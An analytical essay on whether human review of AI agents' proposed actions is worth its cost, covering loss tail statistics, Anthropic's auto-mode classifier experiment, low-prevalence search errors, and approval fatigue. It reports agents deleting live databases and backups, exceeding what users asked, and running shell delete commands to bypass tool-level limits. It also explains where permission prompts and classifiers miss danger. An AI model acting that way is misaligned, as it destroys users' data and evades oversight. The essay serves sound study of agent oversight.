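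Chen and Wang report that the indices for the eight lines range from 0.7 to 1.2. Six are below 1, but only two are significantly below 1 at the 95% level, so the mean may be finite in the other six. If one line has an infinite mean, so does the bank's total. Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin discuss the difficulties this causes for risk management in *Infinite-mean models and the LDA for operational risk*. Embrechts, Furrer and Kaufmann, in *Quantifying Regulatory Capital for Operational Risk*, are sceptical of the estimates because operational loss data barely satisfy the models' assumptions.

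Chen and Wang list many other low estimates of the tail index, including 0.65 for detected corporate fraud, about 0.7 for some wind catastrophes and 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquakes. They were collecting examples of infinite means, so their list overrepresents very heavy tails. Financial returns have much lighter tails, typically with a finite mean but an infinite fourth or fifth moment, which suggests an index of roughly 3 to 5.

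### How estimates go wrong

A lognormal distribution can easily be mistaken for a Pareto distribution with a low index. Suppose losses are lognormal with a median of $10,000, and one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of ten. The true mean is about $142,000, but the Hill estimator applied to the top 10% of a very long record gives an index of about 0.92, which implies an infinite mean. The estimate rises to 1.28 for the top 1% and 1.57 for the top 0.1%. An analyst with only a few hundred losses would never see this rise, because the record contains too few extreme cases.

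Researchers guard against this by testing rival curves. Maillart and Sornette compared the power law with a stretched exponential, a more flexible curve that can imitate it. They found the power law adequate for events affecting more than 70,000 people but not for smaller ones.

This mistake matters less for the value of review than it seems to, because the worst 1% of losses in the lognormal example still cause about 49% of the total. An analyst who reported an infinite mean would be wrong about the tail index but right that a few losses cause much of the total.

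Records also miss small losses. Maillart and Sornette's data contain hardly any thefts from individual home computers, although millions of them were infected. If the analyst sets the threshold too low, the missing losses make the estimated index too low, as Wheatley and colleagues found below $20 million. But they also make losses look less concentrated than they are. If ten unrecorded minor accidents occurred for every recorded nuclear accident, Fukushima would be about 1 accident in 1,900 and would still account for nearly the same share of the damage.

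Real losses are finite because the world contains a finite amount of money, but Chen and Wang argue that infinite-mean models often fit the data better, and that imposing a limit can give unstable or misleading results. Wheatley and colleagues find no sign of an upper limit on damage in the nuclear data. They estimate expected damage at about $1.5 billion a year if Fukushima is the worst possible accident, and about $5.5 billion a year if an accident could be ten times as bad.

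A ceiling also lowers the worst 1%'s share of the harm, as the earlier example of a $1 million cap showed. The following table assumes a Pareto distribution and reduces any harm above the ceiling to the ceiling:

| Tail index | Worst 1%'s share, ceiling 1,000 times the smallest harm | Worst 1%'s share, ceiling 1,000,000 times the smallest harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 21% | 95% |
| 0.7 | 40% | 93% |
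| 1 | 42% | 69% |
| 1.2 | 32% | 43% |
| 2 | 10% | 10% |

With the lower ceiling, the worst 1% of harms cause less than half of the total harm at every index. Their share is especially small at an index of 0.55 because over 2% of harms reach the ceiling, so the worst 1% are no worse than the next 1%. A low index therefore supports the argument for rare rejections only if the largest possible harm is vastly larger than the smallest.

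### Why a quiet record is weak evidence

When the index is near 1, the average of past losses usually understates the true mean. With the index of 1.16 and the $1,000 minimum used earlier, the true mean is $7,250, and the worst 0.1% of harms contribute 39% of it. A record of 100 harms has a 90% chance of including none of these worst harms, and the expected average of a record without them is only about $4,460. The other 10% of records have averages far above the true mean. A company that estimates the value of its reviewers from its own past losses will therefore usually underestimate it.

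If the index is below 1, the average never settles at a fixed value. Maillart and Sornette calculate that the total number of people affected by breaches grows roughly as time to the power 1.4, even if breaches happen at a constant rate. A record twice as long typically has about 2.7 times the total, so its average breach is about a third larger. This is because the longer record has had more chances to include an extreme case, not because breaches have become more dangerous.

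A record with no disasters is weak evidence too. If an agent has taken 10,000 actions without a disaster, the chance of a disaster on each action could still be as high as 1 in 3,300, at 95% confidence. If a disaster would cost $1,000,000, the expected loss could be as high as $300 per action.

### The severity of AI incidents

There seems to be no published tail index for losses caused by AI systems. According to *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026), AI catastrophes have been too rare to estimate even how strongly extreme losses coincide, so modellers have to use data from similar events such as cloud outages. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) bases the upper end of its loss estimates on Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million through erroneous automated orders. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI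 Risk* (2025) starts from losses in a comparable activity without AI, then adds a small chance of extreme failure whose size experts choose. In the last two papers, the heaviness of the tail is an assumption.

Incident databases mostly record what happened and who was responsible. According to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, a similar collection, select incidents individually, while the OECD's monitor groups news reports. News reports are a poor source for small mistakes and for large ones that companies keep quiet.

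Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, compiled 487 public records about AI agents and related systems, of which 184 involved real harm. Most of the others are vulnerabilities or demonstrations by researchers. The registry has a field for financial loss, but Kumar and colleagues could not analyse it because too few records include a figure.

Kumar and colleagues report that, among records of generative systems that took an action themselves, the share involving real harm was 8% for assistants that needed approval and 54% for fully autonomous systems. This difference is weak evidence for approval gates, and Kumar and colleagues do not attribute it to autonomy, because the two groups contain such different kinds of report. The approval group has only two accidents or real-world attacks, compared with 33 in the autonomous group.

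Severity ratings alone don't determine how concentrated harm is. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analysed 1,498 incidents in the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which rates several kinds of harm from 0 to 5. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents are rated 1 and 10 are rated 5. If each step on the scale means ten times as much harm, those 10 incidents caused about 86 times as much harm as the 1,166. If harm is proportional to the rating, they caused about 4% as much. For this reason, Giudici and colleagues treat the ratings only as an ordering. Anthropic's scores for coding-agent sessions have the same limitation.

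Other ratings are even less informative. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), 96% of autonomous-vehicle incidents are rated negligible or minor, and only three are rated substantial. *RiskNet* (2026) fits a power law with an exponent of about 2.53 to the number of news reports per AI incident, but a harmless, embarrassing chatbot error can attract more coverage than an expensive accounting mistake.

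The closest thing to a tail estimate for AI comes from *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026), which tested 21 open-weight language models on 10,000 questions each. Language models and human experts graded the answers from 0 (correct) to 4 (fabricated). An exponential curve was not the best fit for 17 of the models, and a pure power law was not the best fit for any of them.

Two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B, were each wrong 58.6% of the time. But with each extra point of severity, errors became about 4.5 times rarer for DeepSeek and about 13 times rarer for Ministral. If a point of severity means ten times as much harm, the tail indices are about 0.66 and 1.12, and the worst errors dominate total harm for both models. If a point only doubles the harm, the indices are about 2.2 and 3.7, and the worst errors don't dominate for either model.

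Wang also tried to predict the number of severe errors on hard questions from the pattern of errors on easy ones. The prediction was too low for 17 of the 21 models and too high for none. This suggests that testing an agent on routine tasks could falsely reassure its owner. The evidence is limited because the grades describe wrong answers rather than damage, the language models that did the grading agreed only moderately, and the study excluded proprietary frontier models.

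Actual losses can also be small by luck. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) describes three cases in 2025 and 2026 in which coding agents deleted a live database. The hosting platform restored the data each time, although in two cases the agent had also deleted backups. A loss record would list three modest losses, even though two of the companies depended on copies that their provider happened to have.

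Insurers worry that the worst cases are getting worse. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites the change from cases about invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful-death cases in 2025. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has a commercial interest, and a few prominent lawsuits can't establish a trend in severity. The report also estimates that three providers supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. If one of those models fails, many customers suffer losses at once, and according to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), the total has no clear upper bound. A reviewer at one company could stop only that company's share of such a loss.

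### Where the worst 1% dominate

The estimates divide roughly as follows, with shares that assume a Pareto distribution and a ceiling far above the smallest harm:

| Kind of loss | Tail index | Do the worst 1% cause most of the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accidents after 1980 | 0.5–0.6 | Yes |
| Data breaches, by people affected | 0.7 ± 0.1 | Yes |
| Bank operational losses | 0.7–1.2, by line of business | Yes in most lines, and nearly half at 1.2 |
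| Marine liability claims | about 0.9–1.25 | Yes at the lower end, about 40% at the upper |
| Earthquakes | 0.6–1.5 | Yes at the lower end, about 22% at the upper |
| Financial returns | roughly 3–5 | No, about 3–5% |
| Falls in national output | about 4.2 | No, about 3% |
| Losses caused by AI systems | no estimate | Unknown |

The figures for marine liability come from *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry* (2025), which gives the inverse of the tail index as 0.8 to 1.1. The figure for national output is Nordhaus's estimate for economic disasters in general.

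These records pool many organisations, so one company's losses may be less concentrated. Suppose breaches at one company are equally likely to affect 1 to 10 people, 10 to 100, and so on up to a million. The worst 1% would account for only about 13% of the people affected. The pooled record looks more concentrated partly because some organisations have far more data to lose.

A company that uses an agent can check the concentration condition by comparing averages, as Press did, without estimating a tail index. If an ordinary mistake costs $100 of an engineer's time, the worst 1% cause half of the harm only if they average $9,900. The worst mistakes could easily average more than that if the agent can delete the only copy of a customer database, but probably couldn't if it can only edit files under version control.

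## Controlled experiments: whether reviewers catch the rare dangerous proposal

If a few proposals would cause most of the harm, reviewers can prevent that harm only by rejecting those few. Experimenters can plant a dangerous proposal and measure how often reviewers reject it.

### The permission-prompt experiment

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not what the evaluation measured. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because the command existed only as text on the screen.

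The testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. The 95% interval, which accounts only for sampling error, is about 11.5% to 15.7%. Anthropic also tested its classifier, an automated check that replaces most permission prompts in Claude Code's "auto mode", on the same commands. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
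| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, and those who had already answered 50 or more prompts refused it about 5% of the time. The classifier's rate didn't change with session length. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates for testers come from different people. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quick to approve from the start, so the figures could overstate how much a long session makes any one person less likely to refuse.

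With only one command per tester, the experiment also can't show how much testers differ in ability. A 13.6% catch rate could mean that everyone has the same small chance of noticing, or that about one tester in seven nearly always notices. In the second case, a company could use a few planted commands to find the good reviewers and then rely on those people.

The testers had nothing of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful than a developer whose only copy of a database is at risk. But knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The commands were also "clearly dangerous", and a harmful command that arises naturally from the task may be harder to spot than one someone has inserted.

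Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, which it published in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The announcement gives no false-rejection rate for the testers or the classifier in this experiment, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The real classifier is more selective, with blocks in about 10% of sessions at Gusto, one of the companies using it. But the value equation depends on the false-rejection rate as well as the catch rate, so the experiment doesn't show how much more the classifier is worth than a person.

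### What a person adds to the classifier

For a company that already runs the classifier, only 6 of the testers' 143 refusals add protection, because the classifier would have stopped the other 137 commands. Adding the testers' review to the classifier raises the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, about 5%, compared with about 15% of the commands it blocked. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116. The true refusal rate for the missed commands could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%, but chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large. The most likely explanation is that some dangerous commands are hard for anyone to recognize.

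To catch those 6, a person has to check everything the classifier allows, which is nearly every proposal. In the worked example, one proposal in a thousand is harmful and the mean harm is $1,000,000, so a person who catches an extra 0.57% of the harm prevents $5.70 of harm per proposal. The review and the false rejections cost about $3 per proposal.

This assumes the 6 commands were of average severity. If the harms followed a Pareto distribution with α = 1.16 and the 6 were the worst of the 1,053, they would account for about 49% of the expected loss, and the extra review would be worth about $487 per proposal. If they were the mildest 6, they would account for about 0.08%, and the company would lose about $2.20 on each review. Anthropic used its severity scale on real sessions but not on the test commands, so the 6 could be at either extreme.

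A person can also override some of the classifier's blocks. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude sometimes asks the user for permission, and after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approvals. The testers approved 85% of the commands that the classifier had blocked. They might have looked more carefully if they had known a command had been blocked, but the experiment didn't test that. Anthropic doesn't let users approve some actions in auto mode, such as sending secrets outside the company. The classifier is meant to always block these, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

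Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That may be good advice, since people could be more careful when the stakes are real, but the experiment provides no evidence for it.

### Missing what is rare

Psychologists have studied a similar failure, the *low-prevalence effect*, for two decades. People miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, an artificial version of airport baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did.

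In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff ran a similar experiment in which 20 young adults each searched 1,400 displays. Half of the participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Displays containing a tool | Tools missed, no corrections | Tools missed, corrections allowed | False alarms, no corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% | 0.70% |
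| 10% | 19% | 10% | 0.22% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% | 0.06% |

As tools became rarer, people missed more of them but also raised fewer false alarms, so they had become more reluctant to say "present" but no worse at seeing tools. In signal detection theory, sensitivity is measured by d′, the distance between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate after each is converted to a position on a bell curve. Calculated from the averages in the table, d′ is about 3.7 in all three rows, while the criterion for saying "present" rose from about 0.6 to 1.4 on the same scale.

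Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often seen the tool but pressed "absent" too quickly. Responses were 231 milliseconds faster in the trials leading up to a miss than in those leading up to a hit. With only ten people in each group, though, the experiment could easily have been too small to detect a moderate effect of rarity among people who could correct their answers, whose misses still rose from 4% to 10%. Later work found that rarity raised errors even when people could correct themselves. If some approvals are slips of this kind, a short delay with a cancel button would help by giving reviewers time to stop a command before it runs.

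*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Low prevalence produced a large shift in the decision criterion (1.8 standard deviations) and no reliable change in sensitivity. Smaller studies tended to show larger shifts, which may indicate publication bias. Fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had enough reported data to be included.

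The same researchers found no difference between novices and professionals. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found that newly trained screeners also detected more threats when threats were common. Godwin (2009) found the same effect in working airport screeners, who also did worse when they had to look for two kinds of target at once. Someone reviewing an agent's commands has to look for many kinds of danger.

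The clearest evidence about experts comes from breast screening, because Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe showed mammographers the same cancers in two settings, which kept the difficulty of the cases constant. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, the experts missed 30% of the cancers when they were as rare as in ordinary clinical work and 12% when they were common. However, Fleck and Mitroff cite a large radiology study in which prevalence had no significant effect on accuracy.

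People searching cluttered images miss rare targets more often, but this effect may not carry over to reading commands. It depends partly on feedback. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, found that rarity raised misses when searchers learned after each answer whether they were right, but had no reliable effect when they didn't. When people sort ambiguous items without feedback, rarity can have the opposite effect, because they widen the rare category to include milder cases. Someone who reviews harmless commands all day might therefore start refusing some of them. After nearly every approval, an agent's user sees nothing go wrong, whether or not the approval was a mistake. That probably encourages further approval, but no experiment has tested this on permission prompts.

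### Attempts to improve detection

Wolfe and others tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, including making them respond more slowly and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only method that worked was inserting bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback, and it also increased false alarms.

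Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, scattered the extra trials through the task. They had 102 students look for a letter T among L-like shapes in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. In one version, they mixed in 50 more displays that all contained a T and told the students afterwards where it was. Students then found more of the ordinary Ts, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

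In a second experiment, people looked for both T and O, and the planted displays most improved detection of the letter they contained more often. Becker and colleagues conclude that planted targets work only if they closely resemble the real ones. Airports already project fictitious weapons into X-ray images of bags to train and monitor screeners. A company could plant dangerous commands among an agent's requests, but a reviewer who has practised on file deletions may be no better at noticing a data leak.

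In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planting catch trials did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. Motivation may also help. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports gains from making searchers care more about the task and from falsely telling them that they had missed targets. However, reviewers probably wouldn't trust an employer's feedback for long if it misled them.

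*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a coding agent's recent failure also makes reviewers more attentive, but only briefly. In the study, 36 people each received six Python tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed a visible check, and in two it contained a silent defect that passed the check. Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. They fixed 12 of 24 when the defect came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

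Participants who missed a defect usually didn't suspect it, and in 34 of 43 such cases they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Skill mattered more than confidence. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, while advanced programmers fixed 57%. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, but some of the extra time presumably went into the repair.

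The 39% catch rate is almost three times that of Anthropic's testers, who were judging single commands. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, volunteers refused between 45% and 76% of the harmful requests, and some screens told them much less about a request than others. Problems were common in both studies, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. The low-prevalence effect would predict this pattern, but the tasks also differed in many other ways.

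### Fatigue

In Turan's simulation of a tiring reviewer, sending every action to the reviewer let more danger through than having the guard program send only some. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 faultless reviews stopped 80% of dangerous actions at the 35th review and only 20% from the 65th onwards. The pattern was the same at the other capacities Turan tried.

| Capacity (reviews) | Danger let through if the reviewer sees everything | Danger let through at the best setting | Share of actions sent at the best setting |
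|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69% | 56% | 64% |
| 25 | 57% | 42% | 64% |
| 50 | 39% | 22% | 72% |

As Turan says, the pattern follows from the decline built into the model. About two thirds of the 125 test actions were dangerous, a far higher share than in ordinary use. Turan also points out that real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh, so the true figures would be worse. Anthropic's testers caught 17% at their best.

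The testers' figures can replace the assumed ones in a rough calculation. Suppose a reviewer catches 17% of dangerous proposals among the first 50 reviewed each day and 5% after that. Someone who reviews 200 proposals then catches about 8% of the dangerous ones. If a guard sends the reviewer only 50 of the 200, the reviewer catches more if those 50 include over 47% of the dangerous proposals. A random selection would include 25%, so the guard has to be about twice as good as chance. Even a perfect guard would only raise the catch rate to 17%, so the low catch rate of fresh reviewers matters more here than fatigue.

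### How large harms must be for poor reviewers to pay

Setting the value equation to zero gives the mean harm at which review breaks even:

L = [(1 − p)·f·G + c] / (p·r)

With the worked example's figures, the numerator is about $3 and p is 0.001, so the break-even harm is about $3,000 divided by the catch rate.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | Mean harm at which review breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer in the worked example | 50% | $6,000 |
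| Anthropic's testers, early in a session | 17% | $18,000 |
| Anthropic's testers, overall | 13.6% | $22,000 |
| Anthropic's testers, after 50 or more prompts | 5% | $60,000 |
| A person checking what the classifier allowed | 0.57% | $526,000 |

A reviewer who misses six out of seven dangerous commands can therefore still be worth the cost, but only if harmful proposals do at least $22,000 of damage on average. The average might well be that high for an agent that can delete live customer data, but it almost certainly isn't for one that edits files under version control. Users of the second agent would lose less by letting it run without review.

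The break-even point is sensitive to the other inputs. If harmful proposals are ten times rarer, it rises from $22,000 to $220,000. Claude Code's users refuse about 3% of permission prompts, and if nearly all of the refused proposals are harmless, the break-even point rises from $22,000 to about $29,000.

A poor reviewer also does little to make a dangerous system worth using. A reviewer with a 13.6% catch rate raises the mean harm at which the system starts to lose money from about $100,000 to about $112,000, while one who catches half raises it to about $194,000.

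Reviewers might do better by being more suspicious. If the testers falsely refused 2% of harmless prompts, which nobody has measured, their sensitivity d′ was about 0.96. At that sensitivity, they could catch about 55% of dangerous commands by refusing 20% of the harmless ones. In the example, this would be worthwhile once the mean harm exceeded about $44,000. But users would face ten times as many false refusals, and many would probably turn the prompts off.

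### Whether catch rates rise with severity

None of these experiments compares catch rates between more and less harmful proposals, so the evidence on whether reviewers catch large harms more or less often than small ones is indirect.

People say they check more carefully when more is at stake. In interviews before an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, one participant said he wouldn't use an AI's output directly for a high-priority task. But the experiment showed that people know little about their own lapses. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* provides better evidence. People who were rewarded for finding targets found rare ones faster and more accurately when the rewards were unequal than when every target earned the same. This suggests that people can direct their attention to what matters most, although frequency had a stronger effect than reward when the two favored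 different targets.

People miss more targets as the targets become rarer, which is a problem for review because the worst harms are usually the rarest. In a smartphone game, players screened luggage for 78 illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, they spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the 30 that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, the paper behind these figures, draws on millions of trials. The players risked nothing by missing an item, and the rarest items may also have been harder to recognize.

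If reviewers caught 27% of the worst 1% of an agent's harmful proposals and 92% of the rest, they would catch 91% of harmful proposals overall. But if the severity of harm followed a Pareto distribution with α = 1.16, the proposals they caught would account for only about 58% of the total potential harm.

Anthropic could look for such a gap by grading the severity of the commands it has already used, since it knows how the testers responded to each one. A new experiment could show a third of the testers a command that would cause minor harm, a third one that would cause serious harm, and a third one that would cause catastrophic harm. With 1,053 testers, it would probably detect a difference of about seven percentage points between any two groups. The commands should come from mistakes that agents have actually made, because an invented disaster may be much easier to spot than a real one.

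## Review in everyday use: what approval rates hide

An experimenter who plants a dangerous command knows that the reviewer should reject it. In everyday use, nobody has a set of correct answers to check decisions against, and the easiest figure for a company to collect is how often its reviewers approve.

### What users approve and what they never see

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. A plan describes, mostly in ordinary language, work the user has asked for, and plans come up far less often than prompts. People apparently do push back when a question is infrequent and easy to understand. But the 39% is poor evidence that they catch danger, since a user who rejects a plan may just want a different design.

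Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of prompts. The rise to 97% could mean that users became less careful or that Claude proposed fewer bad commands, and the approval rate alone doesn't show which.

Both figures leave out actions that never produced a prompt. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without a prompt. Anthropic says 5% allowed any shell command. Another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

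Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 actions in a week. The user's rules let 800 run without a prompt, and the user approves 194 of the other 200. The approval rate is 97%, but 99.4% of the agent's actions take effect. Suppose also that half of the dangerous actions run under the rules and that the user catches 13.6% of the rest, as Anthropic's paid testers did. The user then stops less than 7% of all the dangerous actions.

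In Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, a writer who tested Claude Code describes often not understanding what a command was for, getting tired of approving, and starting to give blanket permission for common commands. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that people weigh an action's risk and scope and whether it fits the task, but trust in the agent and time pressure also affect how closely they look. They advise toolmakers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since the approvals may reflect fatigue. A "don't ask again" button makes a single approval a lasting rule, even if the user gave it because they were tired.

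Some people who stop approving each action still supervise. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and users with 750 sessions over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupt Claude more, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. An interruption is a kind of rejection that the approval rate doesn't count. It can stop a long task that is going wrong, but it can't recall an email that the agent has already sent. The most common reasons for interrupting were to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) and because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Most interruptions were not about danger.

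### Two reviewers with the same approval rate

Ana and Ben each review 10,000 proposals, of which 10 are dangerous, and each rejects 300. Ana rejects all 10 dangerous proposals, and Ben rejects none of them. Suppose a dangerous proposal would do $100,000 of damage, a harmless one is worth $100, and a review costs $1.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Dangerous proposals rejected | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
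| Harmless proposals rejected | 290 | 300 |
| Harm prevented | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Benefit lost to false rejections | $29,000 | $30,000 |
| Cost of reviewing | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Value of review | +$961,000 | −$40,000 |

An approval rate limits the catch rate, the share of harmful proposals that the reviewer rejects, only if harmful proposals are more common than rejections. If a reviewer rejects a share x of proposals, and a share p are harmful, the catch rate is at most x/p. With a 3% rejection rate, the catch rate is at most 30% if 10% of proposals are harmful, but it could be anything from 0 to 100% if only 0.1% are harmful.

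A manager who suspects Ben and rereads a random 300 of his 9,700 approvals has only about a 27% chance of finding any of the 10 dangerous ones. Rereading all 300 of his rejections would reveal more, because none of them stopped anything dangerous. Rereading Ana's rejections would show that she catches some dangerous proposals, but not whether she misses others.

### Serious harm under manual approval

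Anthropic also compared real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session twice, for the severity of any harm on the 0-to-10 scale described earlier and for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Unrequested harm of severity 7 or more, the level of deleting rows from a live business database, appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode, which uses the automated check. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

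These are shares of flagged sessions, so differences in flagging alone could produce the gap. For example, each mode could have 10,000 sessions, with serious harm in 63 of them, all flagged. If the pipeline also flagged 937 harmless manual sessions and 2,562 harmless auto-mode sessions, serious harm would appear in 6.3% of flagged manual sessions (63 of 1,000) and 2.4% of flagged auto-mode sessions (63 of 2,625), even though the two modes were equally dangerous. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions the pipeline flagged in each mode, so nobody outside the company can rule this out.

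Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode didn't become the default until August. Those who had switched it on may have been more experienced or working on projects where less could go wrong. And because many people have blanket rules, some of the harm in the manual sessions may have come from commands that no person saw, in which case the 6.3% reflects missing review as well as careless review. Anthropic could separate these explanations by assigning new accounts to a mode at random and grading a random sample of all their sessions.

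The experiment with paid testers doesn't have these selection problems, and its results agree. The automated check is therefore probably safer than manual approval as most people practise it, but it is less clear that it is safer than a careful person. In its earlier post, Anthropic reported that the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The check wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. Anthropic wrote that switching to the check is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

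Those 52 cases came from sessions where an employee refused the action or the company flagged it afterwards. So some people do refuse dangerous actions in ordinary work, although Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 52 employees refused.

### Actions that nobody can undo

According to the theory of irreversible harm, a rejection is most valuable when it stops an action that nobody can reverse. Such actions seem to be rare. In February 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of 998,481 tool calls, sampled at random from the public service that other companies use to build agents on its models. A tool call is one action by an agent, such as editing a file or running a search. Claude assessed each call in context and classed 0.8% as apparently irreversible, for example sending an email to a customer.

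If that is right, a company that asked for approval only before irreversible actions could cut 1,000 prompts to 8. Most of those 8 actions would still be harmless, since most emails to customers are.

The 0.8% figure is sensitive to Claude's mistakes. If Claude wrongly labeled 4 in every 1,000 reversible actions as irreversible, half of the 0.8% would be errors. If it recognized only half of the irreversible actions, the true share would be 1.6%. Anthropic checked the ratings against internal data where it could, but privacy rules prevented it from inspecting customers' data directly.

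The sample may also differ from the work of any particular company's agent. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, and sampling by call gives extra weight to long jobs with many small file edits. An agent that answers customers' letters would probably take a far higher share of irreversible actions. Anthropic also looked at each call in isolation, but a series of reversible steps can together do permanent harm, as when an agent lets a database's backups expire and later deletes the database.

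The same analysis found that 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way. That is an upper limit, because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none.

### When agents damage files

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when nobody stops the harm. They collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of AI agents misusing access to people's files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack on the system, and 83 described a flaw that hadn't yet hurt anyone. They excluded cases in which the user had asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and then reviewed its labels.

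User review was a contributing cause in 105 reports, or 36%. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt gave too little information (a few had both problems). For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it also approves whatever code the script contains. One user of the coding tool Cursor switched off its delete protection so the agent could clear duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

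So in most of the cases where user review failed, the user wasn't reviewing at all. That fits Anthropic's figures on blanket permissions, and means better judgement at the prompt would have prevented only some of the damage.

In 77 of the reports, limits on an agent's built-in tools didn't apply to the shell, so an agent that couldn't delete a file with its own tool could run the operating system's delete command instead. Similarly, a user who refuses one command may not prevent the harm if the agent then tries another. Salerno and colleagues suggest that tools should let people say whether they are rejecting a single action or a whole approach.

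Of the harmful cases with a known outcome, 40% were unrecoverable, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to fix. Most users noticed the harm immediately, but in 10% of cases they noticed later and in 8% they remained unaware.

None of these percentages measures how often reviewers catch dangerous commands. People post about a wiped drive, but someone who refuses a dangerous command has little to post about. Public reports probably also overstate how much damage is permanent, because people are less likely to post about a file they restored with one command.

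### Doctors who override most warnings

Medical researchers have studied a similar problem for longer. When a doctor orders a drug by computer, the software may warn that the dose is too high or that the drug interacts badly with another. The doctor can change the order or override the warning. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%.

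In the studies, pharmacists and other experts also checked samples of the overrides against guidelines and patients' records. They agreed closely on which were appropriate. The share they judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%.

| Type of warning | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Warnings wrongly overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose (one study in the review) | 93.0% | 88.8% | about 10% |
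| Drugs that can harm the kidneys | 78.2% | 29.4% | about 55% |

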